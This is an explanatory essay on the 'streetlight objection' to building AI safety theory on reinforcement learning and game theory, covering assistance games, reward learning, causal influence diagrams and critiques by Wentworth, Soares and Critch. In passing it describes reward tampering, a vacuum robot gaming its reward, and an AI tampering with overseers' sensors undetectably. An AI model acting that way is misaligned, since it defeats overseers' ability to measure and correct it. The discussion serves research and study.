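# The streetlight objection to building AI safety theory on reinforcement learning and game theory

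## The formalisms and the streetlight story

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial systems, above all very capable ones, from doing serious harm. Theoretical researchers in the field write down a mathematical model of an agent, often together with a person who wants something from it, and work out what the agent would do. Many of them borrowed their models from other fields. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, supplied the Markov decision process and its relatives. Game theory came from economics, and the influence diagram from decision analysis. The streetlight objection is that these researchers chose their problems because the borrowed tools could handle them, whether or not solving them would make advanced AI safe.

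### The drunk and the lamppost

The objection takes its name from a joke. A policeman finds a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a few minutes, the policeman asks the drunk whether he is sure he dropped them here. The drunk says no, he dropped them in the park, but the park is dark.

The joke has been in print for about a century. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In that version, a man who lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square because "the light's better up here". Nothing in the exchange suggests that he is drunk. *Joke* also reproduces a version from a 1945 joke dictionary that includes the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost.

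In a similar tale, Nasreddin, the wise fool of Islamic folklore, loses a ring in a dark room and searches for it in the yard, where he can see. People often treat this version as the older one because tradition places Nasreddin in the thirteenth century, and it may well be. But the text O'Toole found comes from a 1989 book, and he points out that the Nasreddin stories seem to have changed over time.

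The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into the methodology of science. In a 1964 book on the behavioral sciences, he complained that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the work in those sciences and in the study of their logic. His immediate target was philosophers who perfected tidy reconstructions of scientific reasoning without asking whether these helped explain how scientists actually reason. Alongside the drunk, he described a small boy who has a hammer and finds that everything needs pounding. Kaplan still saw value in mathematics. He had consulted for the mathematics division of the RAND Corporation and credited those years with sharpening his sense of what abstraction can do.

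*The drunk and the lamppost*, a page on a Cambridge University computer science server, uses the streetlight story to advise against choosing a research area merely because the light is good there. Noam Chomsky used it to make the opposite point, that science looks where the light is because it has no alternative.

### Markov decision processes

Consider a household robot that must bring its owner a morning drink, either tea or coffee. If the designer already knows that the owner wants coffee, the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma\rangle$:

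- $S$ is the set of states: where the robot stands, whether the kettle is hot, what is in the cup.
- $A$ is the set of actions, such as boiling water or pouring.
- $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward, here 1 for serving coffee and 0 for anything else.
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

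The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the process got there. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and to solve the MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, coffee now is worth 1, coffee one step later 0.9, and coffee two steps later 0.81. The robot has no uncertainty about what counts as success, because the reward function is part of the problem it receives.

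Now let the robot be ignorant of the owner's wish. The designer can make the wish part of the state and hide it, which gives a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. This model adds a set of observations and a probability $O(o\mid s',a)$ of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every state, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each step:

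$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}.$$

The sum gives the predicted probability that the world has moved to a given state. Multiplying it by the factor in front adjusts that prediction for the new evidence, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees its owner shuffle towards the left-hand cupboard. The owner does this on 80% of the mornings when he wants coffee and on 30% of the mornings when he wants tea. The robot's belief in coffee rises to $0.4/0.55$, or about 0.73, so its expected reward for pouring coffee at once is 0.73. If it spends a step asking, and the owner answers truthfully, it serves the right drink one step later for a reward of 0.9. The optimal policy is therefore to ask, and this follows from comparing the rewards, without a separate rule about asking. Three independent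 clues of the same strength would have raised the belief to about 0.95, and the robot would then do better to pour without asking.

### Inferring reward from behaviour

In both models the designer supplies the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses reinforcement learning by trying to infer the reward function from people's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 definition of IRL as determining the reward function that an actor is optimising from measurements of the actor's behaviour over time.

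The early algorithms assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Even under that assumption, more than one reward function usually fits the behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any data, and the algorithms needed a further rule of thumb to choose among the candidates. The assumption also fits ordinary people poorly. If the owner makes himself coffee on Monday and Tuesday and tea on Wednesday, neither "he always prefers coffee" nor "he always prefers tea" fits all three days.

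The usual repair is to assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, a name that comes from a formula in statistical physics. The probability that a person takes an action rises exponentially with the action's value:

$$P(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a';\theta)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameter that fixes the person's reward function, and $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the return the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. If the preferred drink is worth 1, the other 0, and $\beta=2$, a coffee lover makes coffee on about 88% of mornings. Two coffees and one tea are then 7.4 times as likely from a coffee lover as from a tea lover, so a robot that started at even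 odds ends up 88% confident that the person is a coffee lover. The one tea weakens the inference but doesn't reverse it. These calculations depend on an assumption about how people err, and much of the later dispute over reward learning is about that assumption.

### Games and equilibria

So far only one party has been making decisions with the other in mind. A game, in the mathematical sense, has several players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them do. A Nash equilibrium, which economists and computer scientists mostly shorten to "equilibrium", is a combination of strategies $\sigma^*$ from which no player gains by deviating alone. For every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i$,

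$$u_i(\sigma_i^*,\sigma_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}^*),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ stands for the strategies of everyone else.

Suppose the owner puts out a red or a blue mug before the robot pours, and both score 1 if the drink is right. "Red for coffee, blue for tea" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. In a worse equilibrium, the owner always puts out the red mug and the robot always pours coffee. If the owner is equally likely to want coffee or tea, they get the drink right half the time, yet neither can do better by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium therefore need not be good, and when there are several, the definition does not determine which one the players will reach.

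### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in simply giving a robot an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm. First, a robot that adopts the reward function it infers from a coffee drinker would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the human's reward, which the robot has to learn. The deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the human is just going about his own business, but a person who wants to teach the robot to make coffee would explain the machine, point out the spare supplies and put up with a few undrinkable cups.

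Their proposal was the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, or assistance game. It is a tuple

$$\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle,$$

with separate actions for a human $H$ and a robot $R$, a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, and a distribution $P_0$ over the starting state and the parameter. (The letter $R$ does double duty, for the robot and for the reward function.) Play begins with a draw of the initial state and of $\theta$. The human observes $\theta$; the robot knows only the prior distribution. At each step both observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. In the kitchen, $\theta$ is the drink the owner wants, and the robot scores exactly when the owner does.

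*AssistanceZero* (2025) credits the idea jointly to this paper and to earlier work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal MDPs". Fern and colleagues modelled the human as part of the environment, like the owner above who walks to a cupboard with fixed probabilities. But in an assistance game, the owner chooses where to walk, and he can consider what the robot will infer from his choice.

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how much this can matter. A human makes two items of office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose the human has $\theta=0.49$, so he slightly prefers staples. If he acts as though no robot existed, he makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that runs IRL from a uniform prior then infers that $\theta$ is below one half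 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If he instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that he is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. He loses 0.02 at the start but ends about 4 ahead. Because the human gains by deviating, "demonstrate as an expert would" paired with "run IRL" is not an equilibrium.

The general problem of planning for two actors with different information, the decentralised POMDP, is complete for the complexity class NEXP, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is $\theta$. Suppose a coordinator knows whatever both players know, but not $\theta$, and gives the robot an action and the human a rule such as "if you want coffee, take the red mug; if tea, the blue". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP with $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden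 states, and that for any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same return. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$.

The reduction gives the best result the pair could achieve if they agreed on a plan beforehand, so it leaves out the problem with the mugs. The coordinator must also choose among many rules. With three human actions and ten possible wishes, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning remains intractable at run time even after a later, exponential improvement on the reduction. Most worked examples before *AssistanceZero* had about ten reward parameters or fewer, while the *AssistanceZero* environment has roughly $10^{400}$. Researchers still work on the formalism, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*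 (2026) gives efficient learning methods for a variant in which human and assistant learn over repeated rounds.

### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram represents a decision as a graph, with chance nodes for uncertain events, decision nodes for choices and utility nodes for what the agent is trying to maximise. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. Any other arrow shows that the node it points to depends on the node it comes from. In a *causal* influence diagram, those dependencies are cause and effect, so the graph also covers what would happen if somebody intervened.

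In the robot's graph, an arrow runs from "drink wanted" to "cupboard approached", and another runs from there to the decision "drink poured". Both "drink wanted" and "drink poured" have arrows to the utility node, "owner satisfied". No arrow runs from "drink wanted" to the decision, because the robot cannot observe what the owner wants. Even without probabilities, the graph shows that watching the cupboard could help the robot and watching the weather could not. If utility depends on a score that the owner enters on a phone, and the robot can also edit that score, the graph gains an arrow from the robot's decision to the score. This arrow marks an opportunity for reward tampering, which means raising the measured reward by interfering with the process that produces it.

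### Why these tools looked natural

In 2016, the year of the assistance-game paper, the most celebrated AI system was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It had learned partly by reinforcement learning, from games against versions of itself. Go fits the MDP well because the board is the state, the legal moves are the actions, and a win is the reward. Systems of that kind could not predict in any general way what a person would prefer, and GPT-2, an early language model that could write passable paragraphs, did not appear until February 2019. In 2016 it was reasonable to picture a dangerous future machine as a much stronger reinforcement learner acting in the wider world.

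The best-known worries could also be written in this notation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a vacuum robot from Russell and Norvig's textbook that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its optimal policy is to dump and clean up the same dirt indefinitely. In MDP terms, the robot plans well but $R$ is wrong. A common sketch of a solution was therefore to collect a large record of human behaviour, perhaps the internet, use IRL to extract a reward function from it, and train a reinforcement learner to maximise that function. People knew at the time that this was naive, and assistance games were one attempt to do better.

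The principal–agent problem in economics was another precedent. In it, an employer must design incentives for an employee with aims of his own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the machine case was simpler in one respect, because a machine has no desires of its own. In their view, misalignment comes entirely from the designer's failure to convey the right reward function, and anyone who could write that function down could program it in. This is a fair description of a planner that solves an MDP, but it is much less obviously true of a neural network, whose aims, if it has any, emerge from training.

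Critics of building AI safety theory on reinforcement learning and game theory argue that these formalisms leave out what would make an advanced AI dangerous. The critics include researchers in agent foundations, who look for new mathematical concepts of agency. Defenders reply that using the formalisms has produced precise claims, revealed errors in them, and led to methods that engineers can use.

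## The objection: research goes where the tools already work

Spelled out, the streetlight objection has four premises:

1. Certain problems will decide whether advanced AI is safe.
2. The standard formalisms assume those problems away.
3. Researchers use the formalisms anyway, because they yield publishable results.
4. Results inside the formalisms do not carry over to the systems people worry about.

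The conclusion is that most of this research does little to make advanced AI safer, however good it may be as mathematics.

The assistance game illustrates how a theory could assume a problem away, because the robot has the right aim by definition. A company that trains a neural network has to instill that aim through training and preserve it, and a theorem about the game applies only once the company has done so.

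A theory can leave something out and still be useful, though. Engineers calculate with frictionless pulleys and then correct for friction. The objection therefore also depends on the claim that results don't carry over, meaning that the missing problem changes the answer too much for any correction to fix.

The usefulness of the research depends on whether its formalisms include the decisive problems and its results transfer, whether people chose their topics for noble reasons or to finish a doctorate. The claim about motives adds a prediction that the field won't correct itself, because researchers will keep publishing papers whether or not the papers help. It also weakens the defence that so many able people would surely not spend years on something useless.

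### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth (2024) makes the claim about motives most bluntly in *The Field of AI Alignment*. John Wentworth works on a mathematical theory of concepts, and by "alignment" he means the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. He opens with the joke about the drunk and asserts that a large majority of AI safety researchers and activists are now searching under the streetlight. He refers readers who disagree to other essays rather than trying to convince them, and uses his own to explain how the field got there.

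His main explanation is a selection effect. In his example, Alice and Bob are new graduates who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its human overseers can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, recognises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob gets some toy results, feels he is making progress and carries on, and his funders agree with him. His results are easy to see, even though it is hard to measure whether they have improved humanity's chances of survival.

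Research can drift toward easy problems even if nobody is lazy or cynical. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and that each year 40% of those on hard problems stay, compared with 90% of those on easy ones. After three years, about 6 people are working on hard problems and 73 on easy ones. That means 92% of the people who remain work on easy problems, although nobody judged those problems to be more important.

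Wentworth acknowledges that the arithmetic would be the same if the easy problems happened to be the right ones. The selection model can explain why a field looks the way it does, but it can't show that Bob is wasting his time, a claim Wentworth adds as his own opinion.

He also describes a version of the effect inside AI companies. A hypothetical chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual work, and he needs a safety strategy. He hears from two thinkers. Eliezer believes alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's view, on a loose reading, might sometimes permit racing. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through his company is more favourable to racing than Paul's own. The company is selecting for convenience rather than ease of publication, though both can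 favour the same research.

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he sees newcomers drift towards easy problems before anyone has had time to reward them. He adds a psychological model, which he illustrates with Carol, who starts reading about eliciting latent knowledge and notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect the failure, so nobody could learn from it or train it away. She briefly wonders whether one could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. She sees no way to begin, flinches, and returns to something easier.

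Carol comes up with her reasons afterwards. She may introduce a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it. Or she may say that the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that it will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the harder problem. Wentworth thinks she usually doesn't ask whether solving the easier problem helps with the harder one, because the people around her act as though it does.

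The flinching model is very hard to test. Every reason Carol could give for her choice is already on the list of rationalisations, and some of those reasons are sometimes true. For example, solving an easier version of a problem often is useful marginal progress. One commenter also doubted that the flinch happens much, since the field rewards people socially for presenting new difficulties. Wentworth may be right about many researchers, but to know which ones, we would have to look at the problems they chose rather than their psychology.

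Wentworth's objection is not aimed at reinforcement learning or game theory in particular, and citing it against formal theory as such misreads him. Debate does borrow from game theory, but he uses it as his example because it gives Bob results quickly. His remedy would bring more mathematics into the field. He wants to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because he thinks they can see ways to make progress where Carol saw none, and his model of a healthy research community is the crowd at ILIAD, a theory conference.

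### Does the plan touch the hard part?

Wentworth refers doubters to several essays, including Nate Soares's *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022). Soares belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that pioneered agent foundations. He goes through research proposals one at a time and asks whether each engages a problem he considers central.

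He calls that problem the sharp left turn. He expects that a system's abilities will at some point start to generalise far beyond its training, and that whatever made it behave well will not generalise with them. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for reproducing, though people later invented birth control. The test for a research plan is then roughly whether the plan, if it succeeded on its own terms, would help anyone keep a system aimed at a chosen goal through the turn.

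One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares agrees that truthfulness would be nice to have, but points out that nobody knows how to build a very capable system that reliably maximises even the amount of diamond in the universe, and diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Truth is much harder to define, since it involves what the operators understand and what counts as misleading them. Anyone who could keep a system truthful through the turn would already have solved the problem of aiming it, and the proposal doesn't explain how to do that.

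His treatment of eliciting latent knowledge, Alice's hard problem, is less dismissive but reaches much the same conclusion. He considers a plan to train a second system alongside the first to read out what the first one knows, and then to train away any bad behaviour this exposes. Soares worries that the new abilities might not come from training at all, just as most human technology came from culture and not from genes, so further training might not reach them. He also worries that the first system might develop concepts that the second can't interpret. Wentworth's example of a hard problem therefore fails Soares's test, at least in the form he considers, which is a little awkward for the streetlight story.

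Soares thinks Wentworth's own research on natural abstractions will probably fail, but he still counts it as a real attempt because it would solve a large part of the problem if its hypothesis were right. The hypothesis is that the world itself largely determines which concepts are useful, so people could learn to recognise the concepts inside an alien mind.

He roughly counts three approaches, all supported by MIRI, that attack some part of the problem. Natural abstractions might also help if it succeeded wildly, and perhaps so might very ambitious work on interpretability, the effort to understand what happens inside neural networks. About two more approaches could make a small difference if somebody else solved the main problem, and nine or more either assume the problem away or try to avoid it. The count was slightly better than he expected, but he thinks the large majority of working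 hours go to other work, and he predicts "death by problem not assailed".

Soares drew up this list himself and put his own institute, MIRI, near the top. He acknowledges this, noting that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, almost everyone whose work he saw as relevant. He also wrote most of the opposing speeches and warns that he has probably misrepresented people. More important here, the list includes neither assistance games nor causal influence diagrams. The nine or more plans that fail in his judgment include a political agreement between AI developers and raising a generation of "superbabies", neither of which uses a borrowed formalism. His argument would presumably count against assistance games too, since they assume a robot that already has the right objective, but he didn't discuss them.

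One commenter replied to Soares with such a formal result. The commenter had constructed an agent that provably won't try to kill everyone if a certain parameter is set high enough, and that will provably still match human-level intelligence eventually. The proof assumes realizability, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers, and nobody could run the agent in its current form. The commenter called these problems of computer science rather than philosophy and was baffled that hardly anyone discussed the idea. A critic would answer that the proof moves the difficulty into the realizability assumption. Both sides accept the theorem, but they disagree about whether anyone can remove that assumption and keep the conclusion.

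A co-author of the truthfulness proposal gave a different reply, saying that the group had never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. They hoped that institutions for truthful AI would leave society better placed to deal with it, and that the work would attract people who might later turn to alignment. The co-author couldn't yet see the hard part clearly and feared that working on it too early would produce research that missed the point. The co-author thought it better to build up knowledge in nearby areas and revisit the problem from time to time. This is a respectable research strategy, but an outside observer couldn't distinguish it from Carol's.

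Soares's whole test also depends on the sharp left turn. He imagines an opponent, loosely based on the researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who finds him overconfident and suspects that a little cleverness in training might be enough. If that opponent is right, a plan can fail the test and still work.

### Critch's scores

Andrew Critch had reached a low opinion of some of the same research through different reasoning. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), he gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much contributions to them would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored each area on what a researcher would learn from working in it, and on how neglected it was or would be in 2015, 2020 and 2030. He calls the scores entirely subjective.

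| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect (2015, 2020, 2030) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
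| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |

Preference learning, which includes learning a reward function from people, shares last place for helpfulness. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers well enough to sell them products and get them to click on ads. He also thought progress in alignment generally would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time to negotiate treaties about them. He forecast that preference learning's neglect score would fall to zero by 2030, because advertisers had always needed to know what people want and would keep paying to find out. By 2022 RLHF was the industry's default way of training models on human preferences, so this forecast has held up well.

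Critch's complaint is different. Wentworth's Bob works on debate because it gives him results, whereas Critch's preference learner works on something that business would have done anyway, and the worry is that the extra work adds little or arrives too soon. Critch doesn't object to the formalisms themselves. He lists the 2016 paper that introduced assistance games among his exemplars of human–robot interaction, an area he rates 6 for helpfulness. He gives a 7 to computational social choice, which he takes to include parts of game theory. Agent foundations, which many critics prefer, gets only a 3, though it has the highest educational score because he thinks it does the most to question faulty assumptions.

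Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an early paper on training agents from human preferences, objected in the comments on Critch's essay. He argued that giving developers better control over what AI systems try to do directly reduces the danger that those systems may one day competently do things nobody wants. Critch answered that a world full of systems loyal to their individual users could still be unstable, because the users compete with one another. He wanted systems that also fit into society, which meant being transparent and visibly fair.

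They also disagreed about what happens when research makes AI more reliable. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so research brings the release forward and leaves the reliability at release about the same. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example releasing a system when its reliability and speed add up to some total. In that case, research that makes reliability easier to achieve will make the released system somewhat more reliable and somewhat slower. The value of much safety research depends on which assumption is closer to the truth, and we can't determine that from the mathematics of rewards and equilibria.

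### How one project moved towards the lamp

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who doesn't yet know what he likes. In 2026, its first author, Lawrence Chan, looked back on how the project had narrowed from a wider aim.

Chan started as an intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in the summer of 2017, when Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student there. Assistance games assume that the human knows his own reward function. But people often don't know whether they like durian or coriander until they try it, and they may not know what they think about a hard moral question until they have thought about it for a long time. Chan recalls that Hadfield-Menell had the idea of changing the game so that the human learns his reward by experiencing it. Chan drafted a general version, called cooperative reinforcement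 learning, in less than a week.

Solving it took far longer. Now that the human was uncertain too, the robot needed a probability distribution over the human's probability distributions. The usual planning programs for partially observable problems scaled very badly to this. Chan instead simulated the whole situation and used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network with a memory to act as the robot. By the end of the internship, this worked in a simple setting with one of five standard learning algorithms playing the human.

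The group sent the general version to the machine learning conference ICML, which rejected it in April 2018. Reviewers pointed out that the framework was general but most of the experiments used one simple setting. They also asked what the reader should take away and whether any theorems showed it. When Chan returned to the project that August, the group retitled the paper and limited it to the simple setting, where theorems were much easier to prove. A smaller conference on human–robot interaction accepted it.

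The simple setting was the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. There are several options, or arms, each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards, and nothing else in the environment ever changes. In each round the human asks for an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and the human sees the reward. The robot sees only what the human asks for. The pair want to keep their regret low:

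$$\bar R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right).$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the arm the robot pulls in round $t$. A pair is *consistent* if its regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

Of the paper's results, Chan still values the fourth proposition. If the robot assumes that the human already knows what he likes but sometimes asks for the wrong arm, a sensible policy is to pull whichever arm he asks for most often. Chan and colleagues proved that if the human is still learning and always asks for the arm that has looked best so far, then in some bandit problems the pair never becomes consistent.

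The morning drinks example shows why. Suppose tea is always worth 0.5, while coffee is worth 1 on 70% of mornings and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.7. The owner knows what tea is worth but has never had coffee. He asks for coffee, and with probability 0.3 it is bad. Coffee now looks worthless to him, so he asks for tea on the next two days. If the robot breaks the initial tie in favour of his latest request, it serves tea from then on, and the pair lose an average of 0.2 a day. The owner would have been stuck without the robot too. But a robot that knew he was learning could have served him coffee occasionally, at ever longer intervals, and the group proved that a policy of this kind makes the pair consistent.

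In simulations with four arms and fifty rounds, one kind of human usually picked the arm that looked best and occasionally picked at random. A robot with the correct model of how this human learned added 2.13 to the total reward, while a robot that assumed he already knew what he liked reduced it by 3.95. For four of the five kinds of learner, that assumption left the human worse off than having no robot. But the simulated humans were short programs, and Chan and colleagues listed the absence of real people among the paper's main limitations.

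Chan is harder on the rest of the paper. It presents the fact that a poor learner can be easy to help as a surprise. A person who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure never settles on the best arm. But when rewards take only two values, the robot can work out the last reward exactly from each request, so the pair can do as well as an ideal learner. Chan now finds this pretty obvious. Chan thinks that most of the material, apart from the fourth proposition and perhaps the use of deep reinforcement learning, was there to show competence so that reviewers would take the main point seriously. The setting may have been too simple to be interesting, and it wasn't clear how to turn the insight into a working algorithm. A small application to data from real people would have made the paper stronger.

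Chan says that hardly anyone in AI safety built on the work, and attributes this mainly to the whole family of formalisms. Assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and they weren't very fruitful as theory. The dominant approach became RLHF, a much cruder method in which no human acts alongside the machine and nothing represents the human's own uncertainty. Chan also says that people have largely abandoned the study of reward-learning formalisms. That seems a fair description of what AI companies do, but it is a little too strong overall, since researchers published new algorithms for assistance games in 2025 and 2026.

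Chan doesn't conclude that the early work was foolish. Some of the problems people found by studying the plan to extract a reward function from human behaviour turned out to be real problems for language models.

This history supports the critics' account of motives quite well. The question was good, but the general version was hard to solve and hard to publish, and the version that survived was the one with theorems. Chan has mixed feelings about the trade, because the bandit setting got the paper published but removed most of what had made the original idea interesting. Still, this is one project, remembered years later by someone inclined to judge early work severely. The project moved to a more tractable problem because reviewers reasonably wanted a demonstrated result and one was hard to produce, not because of the formalism, since the general framework could express the interesting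 question perfectly well.

### When the drunk is right

Searching where the light is can be more reasonable than the joke suggests, according to search theory, the branch of operations research that deals with looking for lost things. The following numbers are only an illustration.

Suppose the keys are under the lamp with probability 0.1 and in the park with probability 0.9. An hour's search under the lamp finds them with probability 0.9 if they are there, while an hour in the dark park finds them with probability 0.02 if they are there. The chance of success in the first hour is the product of the two numbers:

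$$\text{lamp: }0.1\times0.9=0.09,\qquad \text{park: }0.9\times0.02=0.018.$$

The drunk should start under the lamp, although the keys are nine times as likely to be in the park. If he finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that they are under the lamp to

$$\frac{0.1\times(1-0.9)}{1-0.09}\approx0.011,$$

and raises the probability that they are in the park to about 0.989. A second hour under the lamp now succeeds with probability of about 0.010, against 0.020 for an hour in the park. He should go to the park, and on these numbers he should search there for 35 hours before another hour under the lamp is worth his while.

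If the drunk has a friend with him, the friend should search the park in the first hour. A second, independent search under the lamp in that hour would add only 0.009 to the chance of success, because the drunk would probably find the keys himself if they were there. Searching the park would add 0.018. This is the argument for working on neglected problems, and it can hold even when the people already working on popular ones are right to do so.

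This arithmetic doesn't answer two versions of the streetlight objection: that researchers fail to move on, and that the keys were never likely to be under the lamp. With these search rates, the lamp is the better place to start only if the chance of finding the keys there is above about 2.2%. In the joke, the drunk knows he dropped them in the park, so the chance is zero and searching under the lamp is foolish. But nobody knows whether a solution to assistance games would help, so a researcher who studies them is in a different position.

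Failing to move on is more worrying than the example suggests. The drunk can tell after an hour that he hasn't found his keys, but Bob keeps finding toy results that each feel like progress, so he has no obvious moment at which to lower his estimate and leave. A theorist could object that techniques developed on an easy problem may later work on a hard one. That is often true, but it gives Bob another reason to stay, one that no single disappointment will remove.

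### The replies

LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth published, invites members to review posts after a year, and the reviews of *The Field of AI Alignment* disagree sharply. One reviewer gave it minus 4 points and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer agreed that streetlighting is sometimes a problem but said Wentworth got several checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of the people entering a major training programme. The reviewer read most of the essay as a complaint by someone with a physicist's taste that other people have different tastes. The reviews also include an objection to armchair psychology about why one's opponents disagree, and the passage about Carol seems to fit that description.

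The same reviewer repeated a point by Leo Gao, another participant in the discussion, that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. On this view, Wentworth holds alignment to a standard that hardly any science meets. A commenter replied that the problem is which work becomes popular, not how much of it is poor, and that in alignment the popular work is poor. The commenter suggested asking whether a result would still be relevant once other researchers had solved the rest of the problem and several things about AI had changed in ways nobody can yet predict. This test is better than asking about anyone's motives, because one can apply it to a particular theorem.

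An approach's popularity may be poor evidence for or against it. In the same discussion, critics of Wentworth recalled that linguists and computer-vision researchers had once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that ignored the real problem of meaning. Many academics also disliked GPT-2 or ignored the early papers on scaling. Neural networks had seemed to evade the hard problem, but the field made progress on it by using them. The people who were sure they had identified the hard part of intelligence were wrong, though this doesn't show that every approach that seems to evade a hard problem will succeed.

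A more favourable reviewer, who gave the essay +4, found its account of flinching insightful but disagreed that good work must start from the big problem and reason backwards. The reviewer argued that someone with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve alignment directly, and that the field might do better to aim for deep scientific understanding. If so, the comparison to searching for lost keys is misleading, because people who study how things work don't always know what they are looking for.

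The appeal to tractability is the reply that bears most directly on borrowed formalisms, and it is correct as a general principle. Wentworth had conceded as much when he allowed that the easy things might be the right things. But the drunk has to multiply tractability by the chance that the keys are under the streetlight. For a formalism, this is the chance that its results hold for real systems, and neither the reviewer nor Wentworth estimates it for any particular formalism.

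## The defence: established formalisms make claims that can be checked

Defenders of borrowed mathematics start from the point that nobody can estimate how well a formalism's results will carry over to real systems without knowing what the formalism assumes. A worry in plain English, such as "the machine might not really want what we want", can be compatible with almost any evidence, but a mathematical definition is precise enough that a specific part of it can turn out to be wrong.

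### Assumptions in plain view

The assistance game assumes that the human has one fixed set of preferences and that both players see the whole state of the world. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the 2016 paper, didn't think the model was accurate. He told Perry (2019), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, that theory and reality would diverge unless people re-examined its assumptions. He described the game as a "related problem" on which researchers could make progress, and said some insights might transfer to the real one.

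Everyone can see where the model departs from reality, so the next researcher can put back a missing feature and find out what changes. This is the defence of using such a model, even though its departures from reality seem to support the streetlight objection.

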